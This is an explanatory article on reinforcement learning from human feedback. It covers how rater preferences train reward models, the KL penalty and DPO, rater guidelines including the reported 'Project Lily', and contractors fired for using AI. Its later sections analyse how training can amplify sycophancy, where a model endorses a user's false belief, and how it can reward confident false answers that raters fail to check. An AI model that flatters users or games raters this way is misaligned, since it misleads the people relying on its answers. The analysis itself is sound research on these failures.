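# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a check on false and biased AI output

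## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it on language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In outline, people called raters read two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second program learns to predict those preferences, and the developer then adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the second program. Company documents also call raters labelers, annotators or AI trainers.

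By 2023, RLHF had become the main way to prepare large language models for release, according to a survey of the method's flaws by Casper, Davies and colleagues, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Developers wanted models that follow instructions, state fewer falsehoods and repeat fewer prejudices. Whether ratings can reduce falsehoods and prejudices depends on what a rating measures.

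### What text prediction learns

A language model first learns to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers feed it an enormous body of writing and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gives high probability to the words that come next. This procedure does not label sentences as true or false. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the training objective does not distinguish between an invented fact and a slightly odd choice of synonym, and that it pushes the model to give some probability to everything people wrote, including bad writing.

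A language model can produce falsehoods for at least two reasons, which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) illustrate in *TruthfulQA* with answers from GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. Asked for the product of 1,241 and 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643 because it had failed to learn how to do the calculation. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. This error came from learning the training text well, since people do write that. Lin and colleagues call errors of the second kind "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that are likely given the training text.

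A larger model should make fewer mistakes in multiplication but repeat more popular misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions to draw out such misconceptions, and the larger models of 2021 were generally less truthful on them than the smaller ones. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The researchers had filtered many of the questions to keep the ones GPT-3 got wrong, so these percentages don't measure how often models are wrong in general. But because larger models tended to do worse, the researchers recommended training models with objectives other than imitating text from the web.

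Would a perfectly accurate library solve the problem? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that it would not. They compare writing with a simpler yes-or-no task: given a plausible sentence, say whether it is valid. Half the test sentences come from error-free training text and half are random errors, and the language model itself serves as the classifier, with a sentence counting as valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. They then prove that

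$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_iiv is its error rate on the yes-or-no ("is it valid") task, |V|/|E| is the number of valid sentences divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues expect to be small after pretraining. Take birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the second term is tiny, and no pattern in the data lets a model work out a stranger's birthday, so the first term is large. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model could escape by always replying that it does not know, but then it would no longer be a good predictor of text.

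The training objective also explains stereotypes, because it rewards a model for predicting its training text well. If that text pairs "nurse" with "she" far more often than with "he", a model that predicts it well will do the same. Developers can filter out the worst material before training, but this has drawbacks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which efforts to make models less toxic also made them worse at modelling text from under-represented groups.

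### Five kinds of bad answer

The kinds of false and biased output differ in what a rater would have to notice, so grouping them all under one heading such as "inaccuracy" would obscure those differences.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Some hallucinations contradict the request itself, so a careful reader can catch them immediately. For example, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, one model answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The false dissertation titles are harder to catch because each looks like a real one.

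Repeated misinformation is false content that was already in circulation, such as the mirror superstition. It counts as hallucination under the broad definition, but not under every definition. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, sets out a framework by Kalai and Vempala in which a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents can contain, whether or not it is true. Under that definition, a model trained on superstitious documents would not be hallucinating when it repeated the superstition. The difference matters in practice because a model can avoid inventing a title by abstaining, or declining to answer, when it lacks the information, but it has little statistical basis for doubting a misconception that appears thousands of times in its training data and that raters may have read too.

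A model can also write disinformation on request, as when a user asks for a fabricated news report to deceive others. The fault then lies in the model's compliance, and an answer that meets the request more fully is worse. Lin and colleagues had this use in mind when they argued that a reliably truthful model would be harder to use for deception.

Social bias, meaning stereotyped or unequal treatment of groups, is often not visible in a single answer. A reference letter that praises a woman's warmth seems unobjectionable until a reader compares it with fifty letters that praise men's leadership. Political slant, a systematic lean towards one side of contested questions, is also often not visible in a single answer, and it can occur even when every statement is accurate. A rater who sees only two answers to one request will therefore struggle to detect either.

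### Why ask people?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. It works best where somebody can define the reward exactly, as with the score of a game, but nobody has a formula for a good answer. Automatic measures of text quality existed before RLHF. ROUGE, for instance, scores a summary by its overlap with one that a person wrote. However, Stiennon and colleagues report that critics had found such measures poorly correlated with human judgement.

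The use of human ratings to train language models grew out of work on robotics and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks that people can recognize when done well but cannot demonstrate or specify. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game and chose the better one. The average comparison took three to five seconds. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The researchers made this practical by training a model of the person's preferences and using it to supply the reward, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

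*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text. Stiennon and colleagues then used it to train models to summarize Reddit posts, collecting 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Feedback-trained models owed some of their advantage to writing longer summaries, but most of it remained after correcting for length. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues used the method on the wide range of requests that customers had sent to OpenAI, producing InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Raters preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

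The knowledge a rater needed changed a great deal as the method moved to new tasks. A rater could judge a backflip by watching the clip. Raters of Reddit summaries had the original post at hand, and "accuracy" meant that the statements in the summary were also in the post. Among the requests in Ouyang and colleagues' study, 12.4% were questions with no accompanying text, and only 2.6% were questions about a supplied text. To judge an answer to a question with no accompanying text, a rater must already know the facts, look them up, or go by how the answer reads.

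### From example answers to a reward model

The InstructGPT paper remains the clearest public description of the full sequence. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts (the text of requests). This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces a model that at least behaves like an assistant.

The developers then collected comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Each pair is a preference comparison, a judgement that one answer is better than the other. The developers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a copy of the fine-tuned model altered to take in a prompt and an answer and output a single number, the reward.

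The link between that number and the rater's choice is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for scoring things from pairwise contests. If answer A has reward r_A and answer B has reward r_B, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Chess players will recognize the idea, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the gap between two Elo ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. Training consists of adjusting the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing, over all pairs, the loss

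$$\text{loss} = -\log\,\text{sigmoid}(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.2. The gap is 1.0, and its sigmoid is 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −log(0.27), or about 1.31, and the correction to the two rewards is nearly three times as strong. Training on many raters' choices adjusts the gap until the prediction matches the share of raters who choose A, so a gap of 1.0 results when 73 in 100 prefer A.

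Now suppose that A is false, and that the rater chose it because it was clear and sounded confident. The loss is still 0.31, and the update still raises A's reward and lowers B's. Truth affects this calculation only through the rater's choice, so it has no effect if the rater did not check the answer, or checked and got it wrong. The rating records only the rater's judgement of the answer. Casper and colleagues similarly observe that the reward model learns from human approval, with no independent record of what was actually good.

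The formula has a second consequence that is easy to miss. Only differences count. Add 100 to both rewards and every prediction stays the same, so there is no level of reward that means "correct". Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, notes that the preferred answer is often not a correct one, only better than the alternatives on offer, and that a pair in which both answers are wrong can still serve for training. (It might teach the model to prefer the less wrong one. It might also teach it to prefer the better-written one.)

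Reward models also predict preferences imprecisely. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models matched the choices of the raters they had been trained on in 72% of cases, and those of other raters in 70%. Christiano and colleagues had already allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person responds at random. That assumption accounts for accidental errors but not for mistakes that many raters share, because the formula treats a shared mistake as a strong preference.

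### Training against the reward

In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to favor answers with higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step. Raters influence it only through the reward model, although developers can collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and repeat the cycle.

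If the policy pursued reward alone it would drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with, and the training objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right)$$

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π_ref the starting model, usually the one from supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the expected reward. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers. It measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. According to Stiennon and colleagues, this KL penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto one stock answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained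 on.

Some algebra shows what the penalty implies for false answers. The policy that maximizes the objective is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) merely makes the probabilities add up to one. So the ideal result of training is the starting model with its answers reweighted. Say the starting model gives a common misconception a probability of 50% and the accurate answer 1%, and raters favour the accurate answer by the same gap of 1.0 as before. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the accurate answer by e², about 7.4, and the misconception is still nearly seven times as likely. With β at 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the misconception all but vanishes. The lighter penalty looks better in this example only because the raters were right. Had they favoured the misconception, it would have buried the accurate answer just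 as thoroughly.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes an accident that shows the separate roles of the KL penalty, which keeps the output close to natural language, and the reward, which determines what kind of text the model produces. A bug reversed the signs of both, and the net effect was that training pushed the model toward the worst possible ratings while still keeping it close to natural language. The model produced fluent text rather than gibberish, but the text was as bad as possible by the raters' standard.

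### Dropping the reward model

Reinforcement learning is costly and can be unstable, and since 2023 developers have had a simpler option. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer that nobody can compute in practice. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. It cancels. What is left is a loss in which the policy's own probabilities take the place of the reward:

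$$\text{loss} = -\log\,\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) thus trains the language model on the comparisons in one step: raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the starting model, lower that of the rejected one, and do so most strongly where the model currently has the order wrong. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as the reinforcement learning version.

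Rafailov and colleagues begin by observing that we want a model to know about a misconception held by half the population without asserting it half the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes less computation to train a model to make that distinction. But the model still learns which answers to favor from human comparisons, so the argument about a persuasive false answer still applies.

### Human ratings in 2026

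As far as outsiders can tell, people no longer supply most of the judgements. Training now also uses AI feedback and verifiable rewards. With AI feedback, a language model compares answers in place of a human rater, often by reference to written principles, as in the Constitutional AI method that the company Anthropic developed for its Claude models. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a final number with an answer key or by running code against tests.

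Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of his course on RLHF that AI feedback has become the default for preference comparisons. Cost explains much of this. He estimates that a human comparison costs between one dollar and ten dollars or more, and an AI comparison less than a cent. He also reports that the leading developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, but he describes the balance between human and AI data in the latest models as unknown. He adds that no open model has yet been released with its human preference data fully public along with the methods of collecting it, so anyone assessing what raters contributed to a current model relies largely on second-hand accounts.

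AI comparisons are also judgements, made by models that learned from human text and very often from human ratings. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates that human data is noisy but has little systematic error, while AI data is consistent but has systematic errors that training then builds into the model. For truthfulness, the rule seems to underestimate the systematic error in human data, because people share many misconceptions.

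Unlike ratings, verifiable rewards test an answer against something other than an opinion of it. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents them as the newest form of training after pretraining, suited to domains where answers can be checked. Developers can also turn these checks into ordinary preference pairs, with a correct solution to a mathematical problem as the preferred answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. Outside mathematics, code and similar fields, there is usually no answer key, as with a paragraph on the causes of a war or a reference letter. Rubrics, which list criteria for a particular request, partly extend the approach to such tasks, and Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, credits them with gains in factuality. A person or a model must still decide whether an answer meets the criteria.

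In the later research that Lambert summarizes, the best results came from sending most comparisons to a model and the difficult ones to people. People therefore do less of the rating than before, and their part of it has probably become harder.

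## What raters are told to do and how they work

A rater's score of 6 is hard to interpret without knowing what the rater had to judge. OpenAI published much of its rating scheme for InstructGPT in 2022, but outsiders depend on leaked documents and individual workers' reports for the ChatGPT of 2026. An instruction guide is good evidence of the task a company set but poor evidence of how carefully people did it. Workers' accounts are better evidence of that. Only tests of the model itself can show how the ratings changed it.

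### What "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" meant

Ouyang and colleagues took their goals from earlier work that called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. They considered a model helpful if it followed instructions and also worked out what the user wanted from hints. For example, a user who writes "Q:", a question and then "A:" evidently wants an answer.

Honesty was harder for the researchers to measure, because they would have had to compare what the model wrote with what it "believed", and they had no way to determine that for a large neural network. They measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are true. A rater can judge truthfulness without knowing the model's inner state, but has to know something about the world.

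Harmlessness covered biased and toxic language, among other things. Raters filled in a form for each answer, with a 1-to-7 scale for overall quality and eleven yes-or-no items. Several items concerned harm: sexual content, violent content, harmful advice, encouraging violence or self-harm (or failing to discourage it), and denigrating a protected class. Others covered failing to follow the instruction, expressing an opinion and making a moral judgement, and one was labelled "Hallucination".

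Raters ticked a hallucination box on the form to mark false content, but the reward model learned from their rankings, and its loss did not include those ticks. A rater who ticked the box but still ranked the answer first, because the other answers were worse or the invented detail seemed minor, raised that answer's reward.

Raters can use the item on protected classes to flag an insult, but not a pattern like the one in the reference letters, where no single letter denigrates anybody.

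A rater's goals can conflict. If a user asks for a persuasive leaflet claiming that vitamin C cures influenza, the most helpful answer is also the least truthful. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness. For the final evaluations, they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which they said were what they really cared about. They had not done this in training because it would have required difficult design decisions, such as when a model should refuse, which they left to future work. The reward model therefore learned from ratings that prioritized helpfulness, and the evaluation instructions are not evidence that OpenAI trained InstructGPT to put truth first.

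### Selection and agreement

OpenAI hired the roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful output. These abilities are different from knowing medicine or history, or being good at looking things up.

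After selecting the raters, the researchers trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Raters had to infer what the person making a request intended, and to skip the request if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that raters may misread what the user wanted because they are not the user themselves.

Raters who had passed the screening agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. The researchers also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the screening test, to see whether the results held for people who had produced none of the training data. Those raters agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates quite high for such a complex task, because researchers in the earlier work on summaries by Stiennon and colleagues had agreed with one another about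 73% of the time.

It is tempting to read these percentages as a measure of accuracy. Suppose every comparison has a correct choice, and each rater finds it independently with probability p. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Setting this equal to 0.726 gives a p of about 0.84, which would be respectable, but also a p of about 0.16, because raters who chose wrongly 84% of the time would agree just as often. The assumption that raters choose independently is also doubtful. If they all take the more detailed answer to be the more accurate one, they will always agree, and they will all be wrong whenever the detail is invented. The unscreened group also agreed more often than the screened one, which is another reason not to treat agreement as a sign of quality.

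### Project Lily

The fullest evidence of current practice at OpenAI comes from a leak. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes a programme in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. Cox, a journalist at 404 Media, saw instruction guides, Slack channels, user prompts and the rating system, and spoke to a person who works on the prompts.

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of what that user has previously asked ChatGPT about. OpenAI filters the conversations for personal information beforehand, but imperfectly. The contractor then summarizes what the user wants, and rates and critiques a set of replies. According to an account of the investigation by Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, the contractor's summary is one sentence long, and the contractor compares four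 replies and must note at least three elements that match or depart from the behaviour expected of the model. The contractor then scores each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies the choice in writing. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* also reports the seven-point scale.

The summary seems to address the weakness that Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged. The rater is still guessing what a stranger meant, but because the guess is written down, someone else can check whether the scores rest on a misreading.

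Much of what the contractors look for concerns style and tone. One guide that Cox quotes specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, raters also watch for stock AI phrasing, emojis, a patronizing tone and sycophancy, which means putting what users want to hear ahead of accuracy. ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but it may not claim experience that it lacks, for example by introducing a recipe tip with "as a chef". This last rule is a check on false statements, and it is unusually easy to apply because every rater knows that ChatGPT has never worked as a chef.

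Sycophancy is harder for raters to judge. They can mark down flattery without any research, but when a reply agrees with a user's claim, they can't tell sycophancy from a correct answer unless they know whether the claim is true. A rater who goes by tone may miss a sober, polite endorsement of a mistake.

The documents describe the task, but the account of what the work is like comes from a single contractor, who called it very rote. International Business Times also reports the contractor as saying that the guidelines change often and have at times contradicted one another. If that is right, two scores of 5 from different weeks may have been given under different rules, and anyone training a model on both would have to allow for the change or treat them as the same judgement.

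### Accuracy in Project Lily

Tom's Hardware says that Project Lily does not grade factual accuracy, apart from flagging obvious mistakes, but it quotes no guide in support. The guide that Cox quotes includes "helpful and accurate assistance" in its description of an excellent response. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI names accuracy as a quality of a good reply without making contractors research every claim. That is probably the right reading, but it relies on one sentence from a guide and one from a second-hand article.

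Tom's Hardware also infers that at least one other team probably evaluates accuracy separately. This is a guess, but a reasonable one. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a follow-up published eight days after the first article, reported on contractors across several OpenAI projects. According to an internal document it cited, such projects can involve more than ten thousand people. Project Lily has hundreds, so others at OpenAI may check facts even if Lily's contractors check almost none.

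Punto Informatico adds that raters pay greater attention to medical, legal and financial answers that cite no sources. Tom's Hardware and International Business Times, which summarized the same investigation, do not mention this rule, so the claim rests on a single second-hand report. It would be a sensible rule, since an error in those fields can damage someone's health or savings, and anybody can see whether an answer cites a source. But to check that the source exists and supports the claim, the rater has to open it, read it and understand it, which in a medical or legal case may take training that the rater lacks.

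OpenAI's stated aims cover factual errors. OpenAI (2025) distinguishes several kinds of risk in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. One is that the assistant pursues the wrong objective, for instance because it misunderstood the task. Another is an "execution error", in which the assistant understands the task but gets it wrong, as when it states an incorrect dose of a medicine or spreads inaccurate and damaging information about a person. Project Lily's one-sentence summary of the user's intent should help raters notice a misunderstood task. It can't help them notice an incorrect dose, because for that they need the correct figure, which a statement of how the model should behave does not supply.

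By a rough estimate, fully checking replies takes about eleven times as long as reading them and going by how they sound. Suppose a rater is given four replies of 250 words, each with ten checkable claims. Reading them takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace, and checking forty claims at a minute each takes another forty, although replies to the same request will share some claims and many claims take far longer than a minute. At the $50 an hour that one contractor reported, the whole task costs about $37 in wages, or roughly $6 for each of the six pairs that four replies yield. That is within Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars or more for a human comparison, so thorough checking of ordinary claims is not absurdly expensive. A company that wants it has to give raters enough time and find a way to tell which of them used that time to check.

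### Raters at other companies

Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses human review to improve its models, as it confirmed to Cox. For Google, the main evidence is a report by The Guardian, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduces on his website (Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*). The report dates from when Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's most advanced model. Thousands of people rated and moderated the output of Google's AI products through GlobalLogic, a company owned by Hitachi, and Google also bought rating services from other firms, including Accenture.

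The Guardian interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic employees. Their accounts can establish that a practice exists, especially when several describe it independently, but not how common it is among thousands of raters at several employers. Workers with a grievance also have more reason to talk to a journalist. The same caution applies to the single contractor on Project Lily.

GlobalLogic's raters worked on two products, the Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. An AI Overview is based on web pages, and a rater with access to those pages can compare the summary with them, as the raters of Reddit summaries did with the original posts. If a page is wrong, a faithful summary of it would still pass. A chatbot's answer may come with no source, so the rater has to find one.

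### Ratings written by AI

In September 2026, Cox reported that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The written rules forbid contractors to use AI. The ban also covers the reviewers who check other contractors' work, and for them it explicitly includes the writing tool Grammarly and AI translation. Reviewers may not run text through AI detectors either, because these are unreliable, according to one of the documents. They are told to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work and to keep their reasons for suspicion to themselves so that others don't learn what to hide.

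Mercor, a company that hires contractors for this work, confirmed the ban to Cox and said that it immediately removes anyone it finds breaking it. Two of the three OpenAI contractors whom Cox interviewed said that people had been dismissed. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. There is thus evidence from several sources for the ban and the dismissals, but it is much less certain how common the practice is. One contractor said that it happens all the time and that, in a group of thousands, supervisors had caught "tons" of people. Nobody has published a count, and a count of dismissals would miss anyone who wasn't caught.

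Reviewers look for signs of chatbot use such as repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI text (too many em dashes, for example) and work finished suspiciously fast. Apart from speed, these signs are features of the writing, so they can expose a contractor who has a chatbot write the critique. A contractor who asks a chatbot which reply is best, enters a rating and then writes the comment unaided leaves much less evidence.

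A contractor who secretly consults a chatbot supplies AI judgements that the developer takes for human ones. Developers now also use AI feedback on purpose, but then they choose the model, write the principles it should apply, and know which judgements came from it. If a developer hired people for a task because models judge it badly, the contractor has reintroduced the models' errors.

Such ratings can also do more damage than careless ones. A fourth contractor, who has trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either choose at random or pick the worst answer on purpose. As quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the contractor doubted that this makes much difference, because hundreds of others rate the results too. Simple arithmetic suggests the contractor has a point. Suppose conscientious raters prefer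 an accurate answer to a more polished but false one by a slim margin, 52% to 48%, and that someone else supplies a tenth of the ratings:

| Source of the other tenth | Share of all ratings that favour the accurate answer |
|---|---|
| Raters who choose at random | 51.8% |
| Raters who reverse their honest choice | 51.6% |
| A chatbot that always prefers the polished answer | 46.8% |

Random choices and sabotage weaken the preference for the accurate answer but don't reverse it. The chatbot does reverse it, because its errors all favour the same kind of answer. These figures assume that the chatbot consistently prefers polished answers. If it were good at spotting falsehoods, it would raise the share of choices that favour the accurate answer, and a contractor who broke the rules by using it would improve the data.

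Cox connects the dismissals with "model collapse", the deterioration that can follow when developers train models on text that other models wrote. As International Business Times points out, his report does not prove that this has happened at OpenAI. Research on model collapse also concerns training text, so the concern applies less directly to raters' scores than to example answers that contractors write for a model to imitate, as they did for InstructGPT.

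### One answer on the form

An invented example shows where this kind of rating catches an error and where it misses one. A user asks, "What year did Swiss women get the vote in national elections? It's for a talk tomorrow." The right answer is 1971. The contractor notes that the user wants a date to quote in a talk, then opens four replies.

| Reply | What is wrong with it | What a rater needs to notice this |
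|---|---|---|
| A. "1971." | Nothing, though it is curt | |
| B. "Swiss women won the national vote in 1959, when the country's men approved it in a referendum." | The men voted it down in 1959 | Knowledge of Swiss history, or a search |
| C. "As a Swiss woman, I'm proud to say it was 1971!" | ChatGPT is not a Swiss woman | The rule against invented experience |
| D. "1971, just over thirty years ago." | By 2026 it was 55 years ago | Arithmetic |

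The contractor's summary of the request is accurate but doesn't help them choose between 1959 and 1971. C breaks a style rule and gets a 2. D contains an obvious mistake, which the contractor flags, and gets a 3. A is correct but bare, so it gets a 5. B is fluent, answers the question directly and adds a detail the user could mention in the talk, so it gets a 6 unless the contractor checks its facts.

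The contractor could reasonably have looked up the year. Three replies give 1971 and one gives 1959, which is reason for suspicion, and a search would settle it in a minute. The contractor should search if the guide requires accuracy, but has already done the job if it is only to flag obvious mistakes. If all four replies had said 1959, nothing on the screen would have prompted a search.

If the developer turns the scores into preference comparisons, as OpenAI did with the rankings for InstructGPT, the four replies make six pairs. Three pairs are ordered sensibly, with A above C and D, and D above C. In the other three, B beats a reply that has the right year, so half the comparisons from this task reward the false date. The contractor's correct judgements about C and D make this slightly worse, since both replies gave 1971.

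The special attention to unsourced answers that Punto Informatico reports would not apply to a history question, and it might not help even with a medical one. None of the four replies cites a source, so a strict rater would take a point or two off each. Since the reward model learns only from differences between scores, B would keep its lead. With the hallucination box on InstructGPT's form, the rater would at least have had to consider whether a reply contained invented content, but would have needed the same search to answer correctly.

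Other contractors may rate the same replies, and some will know the date, but if most prefer B, the reward model will learn to score B above A. A reviewer who knew Swiss history could still correct the score, but one looking for signs of AI use would find none, because the contractor read all four replies and wrote an honest comment on each.

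## Why a preference score can depart from the truth

An error that a rater misses, like the false date for Swiss women's suffrage, brings the model no penalty in training. Other raters may check, and the number needed to outweigh those who don't can be found with simple arithmetic.

### How many raters have to check

Suppose a correct, hedged answer competes with a confident, false one. A share q of raters check the facts and choose the correct answer. The rest go by how the answers read and choose the confident one 75% of the time. The correct answer then wins this share of comparisons:

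$$P(\text{correct wins}) = q + 0.25(1-q) = 0.25 + 0.75q$$

It wins more than half of comparisons only if q exceeds one third. At q = 30% it wins 47.5% of them. A reward model that fits these choices exactly gives it a lower reward than the other answer, by log(0.525/0.475), or about 0.10.

The 75% figure is an assumption, and the threshold depends on it. If the raters who don't check chose the confident answer 60% of the time, about 17% of all raters would need to check, compared with about 44% if they chose it 90% of the time.

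### How training enlarges a small gap

A gap of −0.10 looks harmless, but training enlarges it, because the best policy under the KL penalty reweights the starting model's answers by e^(r/β). To derive that formula, write r as β log e^(r/β), so that both parts of the objective fit into one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right]$$

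With Z as the sum of π_ref e^(r/β) over all answers, and π* as π_ref e^(r/β)/Z, the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the best policy is π*.

When two answers are compared, Z cancels, and training multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the false one by e^(gap/β). With a gap of −0.10 and β at 0.05, that factor is e^(−2), or about 0.135. If the starting model gave the two answers equal probability, the trained model gives the correct one about 12%, so a nearly even split among raters becomes odds of more than seven to one in favor of the false answer.

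| Raters who check | Comparisons the correct answer wins | Reward gap | Its probability after training (β = 0.05, even start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 | 0.03% |
| 30% | 47.5% | −0.10 | 12% |
| One third | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 55% | +0.20 | 98% |

The last row matters as much as the second. Training exaggerates the majority preference among raters, so if ten more raters in every hundred checked the answers, a model that is usually wrong on this question would become almost always right.

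The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the reward model has learned the raters' choices on this particular question. In practice, the reward model generalizes from many questions. Casper and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. If the starting model's confident answers tend to be correct, the reward model learns to favor a confident tone, and training reinforces it. But a reward model might also learn to favor accuracy from easily checked questions and apply this to harder ones. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

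### When preference training increases sycophancy

A user's own mistake is a special case of the undetected error, because an answer that endorses it will please anyone who shares it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when optimization makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Let p be the starting model's probability of endorsing it. Then

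$$\text{change in } p = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\left(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

where each m is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's answers of that kind, either agreeing with the user or correcting the error. Sycophancy rises if m_agree is the larger. Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is close to zero when the starting model is already sure of the facts, since p(1−p) is then tiny. (A large enough difference in reward, divided by a small enough β, could still overcome this.)

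When optimization is very weak, only the average rewards matter, and these are derived from the raters' preferences. For each pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, we can calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers have a higher average reward exactly when the average of these log-odds over all pairings is positive.

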